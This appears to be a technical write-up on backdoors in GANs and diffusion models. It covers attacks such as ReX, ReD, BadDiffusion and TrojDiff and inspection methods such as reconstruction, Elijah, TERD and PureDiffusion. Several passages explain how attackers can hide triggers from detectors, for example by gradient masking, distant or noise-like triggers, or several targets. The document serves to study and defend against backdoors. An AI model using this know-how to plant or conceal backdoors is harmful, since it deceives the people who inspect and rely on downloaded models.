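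There is probably a slope to follow so far from the trigger because ReD, like BAAAN and TrAIL, uses the same weights for the trigger and for ordinary inputs. Training these weights to produce the devil for one input also shifts the outputs for other inputs slightly. With ReD, the ordinary digits changed by an average squared distance of only 0.11, summed over the whole picture. This is too small to notice in a sample, but very small differences can still affect the gradient, and the search adds them up over many steps.

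### Why the search missed ReX

For the digit GAN with ReX, the search stopped at a distance of 816, close to the 821 for the clean generator. An inspector who had only the 816 would have had no reason to suspect the generator. Yet a much better solution existed. The distance at the trigger averaged 0.407 over five triggers, so it was at most five times that, about 2, for any one of them.

ReconD is the worst result over the five triggers, so it is also possible that the search failed for only one of them. Rawat and colleagues do not give the individual results, though they describe the search as "much less effective" on these two models. An attacker needs only one trigger that the search misses, and can look for it by running the same search before publishing the generator.

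Their suggested explanation is that the gradients vanish because of the separation between old and new units. Write $a(z)$ for the signal from the old units and $b(z)$ for the signal from the new ones. The last expanded layer works with the sum

$$a(z)+b(z).$$

The attacker trains the new units to have almost no effect on ordinary inputs. Where $b$ is flat as well as small, its derivative is close to zero, so the gradient comes almost entirely from the original generator. The search then moves toward the best imitation of a devil that the original generator can produce, which would explain why it ended at nearly the same distance as on the clean model.

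The same difficulty can arise with attacks other than ReX. If a backdoored generator agrees exactly with a clean one outside a small region of inputs, their gradients outside that region are also the same. A search that starts outside the region takes the same steps on both generators until a step happens to land inside it. If none does, the search ends at the same distance for both. Perfect stealth therefore defeats gradient search for much the same reason that it defeats sampling. Reconstruction worked on the other attacks because their stealth was imperfect in a way that gradient search could exploit.

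The degree of stealth doesn't fully explain whether the search succeeds, however. ReX changed the autoencoder's ordinary outputs by an average of only 0.0001, less than for either GAN, but the search still found the devil. Rawat and colleagues suspect this is because the autoencoder is much smaller, with 195,000 parameters against more than 2.3 million for the GANs. A smaller model may give the search a smoother surface to descend. That is plausible, but the evidence is one small model, which was also trained differently from the GANs.

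### How an inspector might notice a failing search

The ReX result is a case of gradient masking, a problem researchers know mainly from classifiers. There they search for an adversarial example, a slightly altered picture that the classifier labels wrongly. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) explains that a defence masks its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial example.

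Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six completely and one partially. They distinguish three causes. Some defences contain steps with no derivative or a wrong one. Others involve randomness, so a gradient computed from a single run is misleading. In others, the computation is so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. An attacker could build the first two into a generator on purpose, and Rawat and colleagues advise inspectors to look for needless random or rounding layers. But ReX doesn't need such layers, since the flat gradient may be a by-product of training for stealth.

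Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs that a gradient search is failing, one of which is that random sampling finds what the search misses. This sign would not have helped with ReX. On the digit GAN, the best of a million random samples was at 1814 and the search reached 816, so the search appeared to be working well.

Another of their signs of a bad attack is that it fails even when it may change the picture without limit. This sign is more decisive for classifiers, because some change will always fool a classifier. A generator isn't guaranteed to be able to produce every picture. A clean digit generator may be unable to produce a devil at all, in which case a large distance from the devil picture is the correct result.

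The inspector can test the search on pictures that the generator is known to make, by drawing a latent input, generating a picture and trying to recover an input for it. If that fails, a large distance for the devil can't be used as evidence. But a ReX generator would probably pass, because its old units still provide good gradients for ordinary digits. Plotting the distance around a few starting points has the same weakness. Such a plot revealed a surface full of spikes and false minima in the classifier defence that *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* examines. With ReX, the surface around an ordinary input should look almost exactly like the clean generator's.

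Rawat and colleagues found a search that works better on ReX. It looks for the input that makes the new units respond most strongly, rather than comparing pictures, so unlike ordinary reconstruction it does not need a picture of the target. But the inspector must know which units are new, and Rawat and colleagues concede that devising this search would require significant knowledge of the attack. They report no distances for it.

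In these small generators, the blocks of zeros could supply this knowledge because they show which units belong together. An inspector who finds them already has good reason to distrust the generator, and the repaired search could then show what the extra units are for. The two inspections complement each other here, unless the attacker has found a way to hide the blocks.

### Moving the trigger

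So far the trigger has been an ordinary draw. Rawat and colleagues also tried a trigger with all 100 numbers set to 0 and another with all 100 set to 100. The second lies at a distance of 1,000 from the origin, while ordinary draws lie about 10 from it.

TrAIL performed poorly with these changes. With the trigger at zero, the Fréchet inception distance of the digit GAN rose from 7.9 to 277.5. Its digits were ruined, and a first page of samples would have revealed the attack. On CIFAR10 the attack mostly failed to plant the devil. The distance at the trigger was 257, hardly better than the 263 that the search reached on a clean generator. Rawat and colleagues found no balance between fidelity and stealth that solved the problem. One possible reason is that the weights of the first layer have no effect when all inputs are zero. The output then depends only on constants inside the network, and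 changing those affects every other picture too. With the trigger at 100 the digits stayed normal, but the generator reproduced the devil less exactly than before.

ReD planted the devil in all three places but changed the ordinary pictures more than ReX did. On CIFAR10, the average squared change was 1.3 for a random trigger, 5.9 for the trigger at zero and 4.0 for the trigger at 100. For ReX on the same generator, the figures were 0.003, 0.004 and 0.3, so an attacker who uses ReX is almost free to choose where to put the trigger.

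The paper reports neither Closest1M nor ReconD for the moved triggers, so the effect of moving them on the two checks is partly guesswork. Sampling would have practically no chance of finding the trigger in either place. A search that starts from ordinary draws has to move a distance of about 1,000 to reach the trigger at 100, and it may stop at a nearer local minimum first.

Some searches would avoid such a trigger by design. *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi, 2019) adds a penalty that keeps the mean, variance and further moments of the latent input close to those of a normal draw, because the aim was to find inputs that pass as ordinary. An inspector who used the same penalty could miss a trigger like the −100 in BAAAN, so it seems wise to search both with and without the penalty.

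Still, a distant trigger has drawbacks for the attacker. Knowing the random seed is not enough to produce it, so the attacker needs direct control of the input. It may also require unusually large weights or constants in the first layers, which an inspector with white-box access could notice.

### When the target is a whole distribution

In two further experiments, the backdoor responds to any list whose first 50 numbers are zero and whose last 50 follow the normal distribution as usual, so there are infinitely many triggers. An ordinary draw has probability zero of producing such a list, and even the chance that its first 50 numbers all fall within 0.1 of zero is about $10^{-55}$.

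In the first experiment, all these triggers produce the devil. The devil came out less exactly, with an average distance at the trigger of 7.8 for ReD and 22.7 for ReX, compared with less than half a unit with a single trigger. A search might find this backdoor more easily, though, because a random starting point lies about 7 from the nearest trigger, compared with about 14 from a single trigger drawn at random.

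In the second experiment, each trigger gives a different picture. The target distribution is Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey-scale pictures of clothing, inverted so that the background is white instead of black. The generator produces digits on ordinary inputs and clothes on triggers. Rawat and colleagues measured the Fréchet inception distance between the generated clothes and the real collection, which was 0.97 for ReD, 3.67 for ReX and 0.41 for a separate generator that made only clothes. ReX changed the digits less, with an average squared change of 0.86 against 17.3 for ReD.

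Salem and colleagues had already hidden a digit generator inside a generator of CIFAR10 photographs. The photographs scored 1.6% worse than those of a clean generator, and the digits 3.4% worse.

Neither paper reports what an inspector would find in these generators. Suppose an inspector suspects hidden clothes, takes one picture of a boot from the collection and searches for an input that reproduces it. The generator has learned to make pictures like those in the collection, but may not be able to make this particular boot. Even a perfect search could therefore leave an error well above zero, and the inspector would have to know how close a clean digit generator gets to the same boot. The gap between 0.002 and 821 depends on the attacker having planted one exact picture.

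If the search finds the boot, this proves only that the generator can make one boot. But the inspector can then vary the latent input that produced it. Changing the last 50 numbers should produce shirts, bags and other shoes, while large enough changes to the first 50 should bring back digits. Reconstruction would then have given the inspector a starting point for sampling in a region that ordinary draws never reach.

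Reconstruction can't reveal a backdoor whose target distribution consists of normal outputs. In the BAAAN generator, for example, the trigger limits the output to the digits 0 to 4, and a clean generator can reconstruct a 3 just as well.

### The exact picture and the missing false alarms

In every measurement of ReconD, the inspector searched for the exact picture the attacker had planted. This is the most favourable case for reconstruction, and a real inspector will rarely know the planted picture. The experiments also use only one target icon. The demonstrations Rawat and colleagues released show attacks on StyleGAN and WaveGAN, so anyone who wants to repeat the small experiments with other targets probably has to rebuild the models first.

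The paper gives no false-positive rate, and three clean generators are too few to estimate one. If the threshold had been fixed at 1 in advance, all three would have passed, but with 95% confidence this rules out only false-positive rates above 63%. At a rate of 63%, all three would still pass about one time in twenty.

The devil also makes the clean generators look especially safe, because Rawat and colleagues chose it to be hard to imitate. Pasquini and colleagues ran a similar search on clean GANs, using pictures from other common datasets as targets. For a CIFAR10 generator with 100 latent numbers and no penalty on the input, the average squared error was 0.0089 per colour value, or about 27 over the 3,072 values in a picture. If both groups scaled their pixels in the same way, this is only a tenth of the clean generator's distance from the devil. A threshold of 100, which looks cautious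 in the table above, would then have flagged a clean generator on an average picture.

A threshold of 1 would still have worked on average, but the distance also depends on the size of the latent input. When the input has 512 numbers instead of 100, the average total in the same experiments falls to about 8, so a threshold that suits a small generator may produce false alarms on a larger one. An inspector also could not dismiss these matches as coming from unusual inputs. When Pasquini and colleagues added their penalty, every input they found for the CIFAR10 generators passed their statistical test for an ordinary draw.

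## A face generator with a hidden stop sign, and what reconstruction must know

The pictures in those experiments are at most 32 pixels wide. Rawat and colleagues also planted a stop sign in StyleGAN, the large face generator, and a drum sound in a piano music generator. These two models are the closest to what a company might download, but the paper reports far fewer measurements for them.

### How the stop sign got in

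StyleGAN works in two stages. An eight-layer mapping network turns the latent input $z$ into a second list of 512 numbers, $w$. A synthesis network then builds the picture from coarse to fine, taking input at 18 points. In the original design, all 18 points receive the same $w$.

The synthesis network also accepts 18 different lists, however. Someone who supplies them controls 9,216 numbers instead of 512 and can get much more varied pictures. Rawat and colleagues first searched for 18 lists that make the unmodified synthesis network draw a stop sign. Then they replaced the step that copies $w$ 18 times with a trainable layer with 512 inputs and 9,216 outputs. They trained this layer to produce the stop-sign lists for one randomly drawn trigger and the usual copies of $w$ for every other input. This is a form of ReX, the attack that adds new weights and leaves the old ones unchanged.

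The layer adds 4.7 million parameters to StyleGAN's 26.2 million, an increase of about 18%. The whole attack took less than a day on one V100 processor, a small fraction of the time needed to train StyleGAN. Across 10,000 ordinary inputs, pixel values changed by just over 2% on average. The stop sign has visible flaws in its centre and in the background below it, but these were already present when Rawat and colleagues fed the 18 lists directly into the synthesis network.

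The piano generator is a WaveGAN, which produces one-second sound clips as lists of 16,384 numbers. Ten triggers all produce the same drum sound. ReX and ReD reproduced the drum about equally well, but ReD changed the ordinary piano clips far more, with an average squared distance of 3,028.9, compared with 1.4 for ReX. A filter at the end of WaveGAN made the gradients poor, so Rawat and colleagues worked out what the drum should look like before the filter and used that as the training target. An inspector who searches by gradient would have the same problem with the filter and could use the same solution.

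### Whether reconstruction is the only way to find it

In the small generators, blocks of zeros in the weights revealed ReX. The new layer in StyleGAN has no such blocks, and Rawat and colleagues conclude that reconstruction seems to be the only way to detect the backdoor. But for StyleGAN and WaveGAN, they report neither a reconstruction distance nor a distance for the closest of a million samples. For StyleGAN, they measured the average pixel change and judged the stop sign and the pictures near the trigger by eye.

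The claim that a search would find the stop sign is therefore an inference, and the closest evidence is against it, since the search failed on ReX in both small GANs. In their summary table, Rawat and colleagues credit only static inspection (reading the architecture and weights) with detecting ReX, note that it takes significant information or expertise, and leave the entry for reconstruction blank. If static inspection fails on StyleGAN, as they write in the text, no method has been shown to work against this backdoor. The missing distance would be easy to measure on the models that Rawat and colleagues released.

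Rawat and colleagues may also be too pessimistic about static inspection. The published StyleGAN has a copying step at this point in the network, with no trainable weights, so an inspector who compares the download with the published design will find a layer of 4.7 million weights in its place. They consider an 18% increase in parameters too small to arouse suspicion immediately, which is fair if the inspector only counts parameters. The attacker could also describe the added layer as an improvement.

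The weights themselves may also reveal more than their normal appearance suggests. Suppose the new layer only multiplies $w$ by a matrix and adds constants. Ordinary lists $w$ presumably vary in all 512 directions, so a layer that copied every one of them exactly would also copy the trigger's, and the generator would draw a face. The attacker has to accept some error on ordinary inputs. Let $v$ be the displacement from the 18 copies of the trigger's $w$ to the stop-sign lists. The layer that changes ordinary lists least, in mean square, outputs the 18 copies of $w$ plus $\varphi(w)\,v$, where $\varphi$ is a linear function plus a constant that equals 1 at the trigger and is otherwise as small as possible. Its mean square over ordinary inputs is

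$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\varphi(w)^2\bigr]=\frac{1}{1+\lVert u^*\rVert^2}\approx\frac{1}{513}.$$

Here $u^*$ is the trigger's $w$, rescaled so that the entries of ordinary lists are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. If the trigger is an ordinary draw, $\lVert u^*\rVert^2$ averages 512, so an ordinary face typically shifts towards or away from the stop sign by $1/\sqrt{513}$, or about 4%, of the length of $v$. The measured pixel change of 2% is of the same order, though the units differ.

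If this is roughly how the trained layer works, an inspector has two advantages. The function $\varphi$ has the same slope everywhere, so a search may have a direction to follow even far from the trigger, which it seems to have lacked in the small GANs backdoored with ReX. The inspector can also subtract the copying matrix from the layer's weights. In the ideal case every column of the remainder is a multiple of $v$, so the inspector would have a description of the target without guessing it. Rawat and colleagues report neither test. An attacker could probably defeat both by using two layers with a nonlinear step between them, since such a pair can respond only to a small region around the trigger.

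### A stop sign in a clean generator

The attack started from lists that make an unmodified synthesis network generate a stop sign. Every copy of StyleGAN can therefore generate one if the search can set the 18 lists freely.

Rawat and colleagues took this method from Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, who wanted to edit photographs and had no interest in backdoors. They tried to reproduce 25 pictures of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings with a StyleGAN trained only on faces. For each picture $x$, they searched for the 18 lists, written together as $w^+$, that minimise

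$$L_{\text{percept}}\bigl(G(w^+),x\bigr)+\frac{1}{N}\bigl\lVert G(w^+)-x\bigr\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $N$ is the number of colour values in the picture. The first term compares the two pictures by the features that VGG-16, an image classifier, computes from them. When Abdal and colleagues left this term out, the results for pictures such as the car and the painting drifted towards an average face. A search took 5,000 steps and less than seven minutes.

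| Picture | Final loss (face = 1) | Distance of the lists from those of the average face |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 1.0 | 31 |
| Cat | 2.4 | 71 |
| Dog | 3.0 | 75 |
| Car | 4.5 | 83 |
| Painting | 11.4 | 104 |

The cats and cars came out worse than the faces, but their quality was reasonable. Abdal and colleagues suspect that the early layers still produce a face and the later ones paint over it. Averaging the lists for two cars or two cats gave poor blends, and blends between different classes showed the outlines of human faces. Searching over a single $w$ gave no reasonable results, and searching over $z$ was no easier. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, describes a successor, Image2StyleGAN++, which also adjusts StyleGAN's noise inputs to capture fine detail.

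The 18 lists are the worst search space for detecting this backdoor, although an inspector might well choose them because they give the closest matches. The new layer comes before the lists and the synthesis network after it is unchanged, so a search over the lists bypasses the layer and gives the same result on the clean and the backdoored generator. A search over $z$ has to pass through the layer, so a close match there is much better evidence.

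Even so, a match from $z$ is not conclusive. Pasquini and colleagues forced Progressive GAN, an older face generator, to produce pictures such as handwritten digits from latent inputs chosen to look ordinary. Clean generators vary in how easily they do this. Among small generators with 100 latent numbers and no penalty on the input, the average squared error per colour value was 0.012 for one trained on photographs of house numbers and 0.040 for one trained on digits with coloured backgrounds. Only the first could recognisably reproduce pictures unlike its training data. Pasquini and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of the house-number photographs. They also found that some GANs built from residual blocks resisted even when trained on the varied pictures of CIFAR10.

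The inspector therefore needs a clean generator of a similar design, with a similar latent input and similar training data, to find out what distance to expect. *GAN-Leaks* offers a way to use one. Some pictures are easy for any generator to reproduce and others are hard for all of them, so the method subtracts the distance that a reference generator $G_r$ achieves on the same picture:

$$\min_z\lVert G^*(z)-x\rVert_2^2\;-\;\min_z\lVert G_r(z)-x\rVert_2^2 .$$

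A strongly negative value means that the suspect generator reproduces $x$ much better than the reference does. In the *GAN-Leaks* experiments, which were about training data rather than backdoors, this correction improved the results in every setting. With the devil's face and the digit GANs described earlier, the difference would be about −821 for ReD and −5 for ReX. The subtraction guards against false alarms, but it doesn't help if the search has missed the target.

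### From an exact picture to a vague suspicion

The quantity the search should minimise depends on what the inspector knows about the target. Rawat and colleagues report results only for an inspector who has the exact target picture.

Such an inspector can keep the squared pixel distance, but that measure can miss a different photograph of a stop sign or the same photograph shifted to one side. Even with the attacker's own photograph, the distance in StyleGAN would not reach zero, because the generator draws the sign with flaws.

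With a few examples $x_1,\dots,x_k$ of the kind of picture the attacker might want, it makes more sense to compare features than pixels:

$$\min_z\;\min_{1\le i\le k}\;\lVert F(G^*(z))-F(x_i)\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $F$ might be the features from VGG-16. In practice this means $k$ separate searches, of which the inspector keeps the best. The search can now find a stop sign photographed from another angle, but it will probably miss a target that resembles none of the examples. The inspector also has to accept looser matches, which a clean generator is more likely to produce.

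Someone who fears a class of content, such as traffic signs or nudity, can use a classifier that gives the probability $p_c(x)$ that a picture $x$ belongs to the class $c$:

$$\min_z\;-\log p_c(G^*(z)).$$

This misses everything outside the class, and everything inside it that the classifier fails to recognise. The search may also exploit the classifier's mistakes and return a face with a faint pattern that the classifier mislabels as a stop sign. A person, or at least a second classifier, has to check the result before anyone accuses the supplier.

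The weakest assumption is that the target is unlike the training pictures $x_1,\dots,x_m$. The inspector then looks for the output farthest from all of them:

$$\min_z\;\Bigl[-\min_{1\le j\le m}\lVert F(G^*(z))-F(x_j)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\rho(z)\Bigr].$$

The penalty $\rho(z)$, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the search away from extreme inputs, where a clean generator may produce garbage too. This loss does not favour a stop sign over a badly smeared face, so the search will tend to stop at whichever strange picture is easiest to reach. It can therefore miss a target that is less strange than the generator's own failures.

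### Biased and personal data

None of these losses works well if the attacker's target consists of normal-looking data. If the trigger slants the data against a disadvantaged group, for instance, the inspector has to search for an input that skews a whole batch. One way is to split the latent input into a part $s$, which the search controls, and a part $r$, which stays random. Let $h$ be 1 if an output shows a member of the group in a favourable role and 0 otherwise. The search then minimises

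$$-\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_r\bigl[h(G^*(s,r))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[h(G^*(z))\bigr]\Bigr| .$$

The inspector has to guess which property the attacker skewed and which part of the input controls it. False alarms are also likely, because parts of a clean generator's latent input may well influence sex or age, and holding those parts constant would skew the batch even without a backdoor.

Rawat and colleagues also imagine a generator that supplies anonymised data but produces real personal data when triggered. If the inspector has a record that must not come out, the problem resembles membership inference, which asks whether a given record was in a model's training data. Researchers in that field had already tried both sampling and reconstruction. Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, drew a million samples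 $g_1,\dots,g_n$ from a generator and computed the share that fell within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the record $x$:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\bigl[d(g_i,x)\le\varepsilon\bigr].$$

A higher share suggests that the generator learned from $x$. Their reconstruction test works only for variational autoencoders. It passes $x$ repeatedly through the encoder and decoder and measures the average error. This requires access to the encoder but no search.

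Hilprecht and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a tenth of the MNIST training digits and mixed 100 of its training pictures with 100 others. Sampling identified the training pictures with 60% accuracy and reconstruction with 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the task was only to decide which of two sets of 100 pictures came from the training data, both methods were right almost every time. For a GAN, sampling chose the right set about 75% of the time. A regulator can therefore test a list of a hundred suspected patients much more reliably than a single name.

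The choice of distance $d$ also matters. On CIFAR10, comparing colour histograms did no better than guessing. For single pictures from the autoencoder, whose samples were very blurry, a distance based on the main patterns of variation in the pixels reached 52%, while reconstruction reached 98.5%.

Sampling had some success on the digits because training data lie among a generator's ordinary outputs, where a million samples can come close to them. Records an attacker has hidden behind a trigger need not affect ordinary outputs, so an inspector looking for them would have to rely on reconstruction. A match would not show whether somebody planted the record or the model memorised it by accident. Either would be reason enough to reject a generator sold as a source of anonymised data.

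## Recovering the trigger of a diffusion model and inspecting what it produces

Reconstruction usually depends on a good guess at the attacker's target, but with a diffusion model an inspector can sometimes search for the trigger instead. The common attacks train the network to respond to the trigger in a particular way at every denoising step, so the inspector can look for an input that produces this response, run the model on it and examine the images it generates.

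### How the attacks shift the starting noise

A diffusion model starts from a picture of pure noise, with one normally distributed random number for every colour value, and removes the noise in many small steps. To train it, developers blend a real picture $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last step $T$, where only noise is left. A network $M$ learns to predict $\epsilon$ from the blend and the step number. To make a new picture, the software draws $x_T$ as pure noise and works backwards:

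$$x_{t-1}=\frac{x_t-c_t\,M(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}+\sigma_t\epsilon' ,\qquad c_t=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the factor, just below 1, by which $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks at step $t$, and $\sigma_t\epsilon'$ is a little fresh noise. Truong and colleagues explain in their survey that the original method needs many steps, such as 1,000, because the calculation is accurate only when each step is small. Newer samplers skip many of these steps.

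Two attacks from 2023, BadDiffusion by Chou, Chen and Ho and TrojDiff by Chen, Song and Li, teach the network a second route from noise to picture. For part of the training, the attacker replaces the real picture with the target $x_0^*$ and mixes in a growing amount of the trigger $\delta$, which is itself a picture, such as a grey box or a stop sign. In BadDiffusion the blend is

$$x_t^*=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0^*+(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,\delta+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

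At step $T$ this is practically $\delta+\epsilon$. The network learns to turn noise centred on $\delta$ into the target and noise centred on zero into an ordinary picture. TrojDiff also weakens the noise, so generation starts from $(1-\gamma)\delta+\gamma\epsilon$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. It also requires the attacker to switch the software to a separate denoising procedure. VillanDiffusion, a later attack by the same team as BadDiffusion, covers more types of diffusion model and sampler.

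As with the GANs, ordinary sampling has practically no chance of producing such a trigger. If the trigger adds 1 to every colour value in a patch of 14 by 14 pixels, the chance that ordinary noise averages at least 0.5 over that patch is about $4\times10^{-34}$.

### The trace in the network's output

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, describe what they call the first method for detecting and removing backdoors in diffusion models. The inspector needs white-box access, but no real pictures and no knowledge of the trigger or target. The method relies on the fact that a triggered model has to get rid of the trigger on the way to the target, a portion at each step. When the noise contains the trigger, the network's average prediction should therefore contain a fixed share $\lambda$ of it. The inspector searches for a shift $\tau$ with this property at step $T$, where denoising begins,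 by minimising

$$\bigl\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}[M(\epsilon+\tau,T)]-\lambda\tau\,\bigr\rVert .$$

This takes much less computation than a search through the whole model, which would have to follow the gradient back through every denoising step. For pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, An and colleagues make 100 updates with 100 noise samples each. That requires 10,000 runs of the network, as many as generating ten pictures at 1,000 steps each, plus the computation for the gradients.

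They tried values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 on some of their models and got the best detection with 0.5. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, supply a reason. In BadDiffusion, the step from $x_{t-1}^*$ to $x_t^*$ adds $(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\,\delta$. On the way back, the network's output has to cancel this addition, and equating the two terms gives

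$$\lambda_t=\frac{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}=\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}} .$$

At step $T$, $\bar\alpha_t$ is almost 0 and $\alpha_t$ almost 1, so $\lambda_T$ is very close to one half. The formula for TrojDiff also comes to about half the shift in the starting noise.

A small loss does not prove that the model has a backdoor, because the loss is close to zero for any model when $\tau$ is zero. The input is then ordinary noise, and the network's average prediction is about zero. The search starts from random values between 0 and 1, and in a backdoored model it will hopefully settle on something like the trigger before it reaches zero. A clean network has no trigger to find. Its input at step $T$ is nearly all noise, so it presumably returns more than half of a shift as if it were noise too, which would push $\tau$ towards zero. Truong and Le cite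 *TERD* (2024), by Mo, Huang and colleagues, which found that triggers recovered from clean models end up close to zero everywhere.

### From a recovered trigger to a verdict

Because the loss cannot settle the question, An and colleagues look at what the recovered trigger does. They add $\tau$ to 16 samples of noise, generate 16 pictures and compute two numbers. The uniformity score is the average distance between two of the pictures, taken over all 120 pairs:

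$$S=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert ,\qquad n=16 .$$

Despite its name, the score is low when the pictures are alike. The total-variation loss measures how grainy a picture is, usually by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\sum_{a,b}\bigl(|x_{a+1,b}-x_{a,b}|+|x_{a,b+1}-x_{a,b}|\bigr).$$

It helps because the attacker's target is a proper image, while a clean model often produces poor images when it starts from shifted noise it wasn't trained on.

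An inspector who has some backdoored models can train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to classify new models from the two numbers. An and colleagues always tested it on an attack that was not in its training data. An inspector with only clean models can set a threshold for either number at the 5th percentile of the clean models and flag any model below it.

Elijah was tested on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, most of them trained on CIFAR10 or celebrity faces. Across seven combinations of attack and model type, the random forest classified 98.36% to 100% of models correctly, compared with 92.04% to 100% for the uniformity threshold alone and 96.36% to 100% for the total-variation threshold. Elijah also found every backdoor in one series of tests that varied the trigger size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 pixels, and in another that varied the share of poisoned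 data from 5% to 90%. However, only a fifth of the clean models were held back for testing, so the false-alarm rate is based on about 30 models.

The recovered trigger usually looks different from the attacker's. In one experiment, An and colleagues retrained a backdoored model for 20 updates until the original trigger stopped working, but their search found another trigger that still produced the target. As with the small GANs, blocking one known input does not remove the backdoor.

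Elijah's developers also tried to build backdoors that it would miss. One attempt penalised the shift at step $T$ during the attack, and another introduced the shift only from step $T-1$ onwards. Neither produced a working backdoor. Both attempts kept the basic design in which the trigger is a shift of the noise.

### What the inspector now assumes about the target

The inspector no longer has to know the target, but the uniformity score works only if triggered outputs resemble one another. Suppose ordinary pictures from a model lie about 1 apart, while two copies of the same target lie 0.02 apart. The inspector generates four pictures with the trigger and compares all six pairs.

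| What the trigger produces | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a pink hat | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| A hat, a hat, a cat and a shoe | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary pictures with a fixed patch | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The hat is easy to detect. With three targets, the average distance is only a little lower than for ordinary pictures, even though the attacker chose every output. In the last row, the patch covers a sixteenth of the picture and the rest varies as usual, so the distance is multiplied by $\sqrt{15/16}$, a drop of about 3%. The patch therefore barely affects the score, although a person who saw the four pictures would notice it immediately.

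*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences for diffusion models, distinguishes five kinds of target: a fixed image, an added patch, an added object, a replaced object and a changed style. Only a fixed image makes all the triggered pictures nearly identical. An inspector could look for the other kinds with a distance measure that compares objects or styles instead of pixels, but would need some idea of what the outputs have in common.

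### Testing the trigger as well as the pictures

TERD, the method of Mo and colleagues, recovers a trigger but judges the trigger instead of the pictures it produces. According to Truong and Le, it searches for a trigger that makes the denoising results from two different noise samples agree. It then generates pictures with this trigger and uses them in place of the true target to refine the trigger. Finally, TERD uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the distribution of the recovered trigger's values is from that of normal noise. A large divergence counts as evidence of a backdoor.

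PureDiffusion, the framework of Truong and Le, tests both the trigger and the pictures. Its search begins by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\bigl\lVert M(x_t^*(\delta,\epsilon),t)-\lambda_t\delta\bigr\rVert_2^2 ,$$

which is close to Elijah's loss but covers the first 50 denoising steps instead of one. A further search then refines the trigger so that the network's predictions from two noise samples agree once the known noise is subtracted. With 50 steps, the search takes about 40 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

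Each attack has its own formula for $\lambda_t$, so the inspector has to assume a particular attack to use one. Truong and Le propose that the inspector instead plant a backdoor of their own in a copy of the model and measure $\lambda_t$ there. They say that this also works without access to the weights. But the method requires fine-tuning the copy, and the search computes gradients through the network, so it is hard to see how an inspector with access only to inputs and outputs could use it.

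Once PureDiffusion has a candidate trigger, it generates $K$ pictures with it and $K$ without, and computes the average pairwise distance in each batch. It flags the model if

$$S_{\text{without trigger}}\;\ge\;5\,S_{\text{with trigger}} .$$

This rule compares the model with itself, so the inspector needs no clean models to set a threshold. But Truong and Le considered it insufficient on its own, because an attacker can plant several targets. If a trigger produces $m$ targets equally often, and the targets lie as far apart as ordinary pictures do, two outputs differ with probability $1-1/m$. The ratio of the two scores is then about

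$$\frac{m}{m-1},$$

which is 2 for two targets and 1.5 for three. To reach 5 with two targets, one of them would have to appear at least 89% of the time. PureDiffusion therefore also tests the recovered trigger's divergence from normal noise, as TERD does, and flags the model if either test is positive.

In an experiment with three targets per model, the output test caught 52.46% of the backdoored models and the trigger test caught 97.11%. The simple calculation predicts a lower rate for the output test, so the recovered triggers may often have produced one target more than the others. When the attacker instead made the trigger resemble normal noise, the output test caught 96.52% and the trigger test only 23.65%. Used together, the two tests caught 97.92% of the three-target models and 97.02% of the models with noise-like triggers. Truong and Le did not test an attack that combines several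 targets with a noise-like trigger.

The false-alarm figures from this experiment are inconsistent. With three targets, the output test passed 93.22% of the clean models, the trigger test 98.76% and the combination 98.90%. A combination that raises an alarm whenever either test does cannot pass more clean models than the output test alone. The figures must come from different models or thresholds, or the tests must have been combined by a different rule.

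Truong and Le also compared all three methods on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models, mainly trained on CIFAR10. The default triggers were those supplied with the attacks, such as a box or a small stop sign. The difficult ones included warning signs and a large stop sign. Each cell gives the percentage of backdoored models flagged, then the percentage of clean models wrongly flagged.

| Attack | Triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
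|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | default | 89 / 53 | 96 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| | difficult | 25 / 50 | 12 / 0 | 93 / 0 |
| TrojDiff | default | 43 / 13 | 93 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| | difficult | 16 / 17 | 65 / 0 | 98 / 0 |
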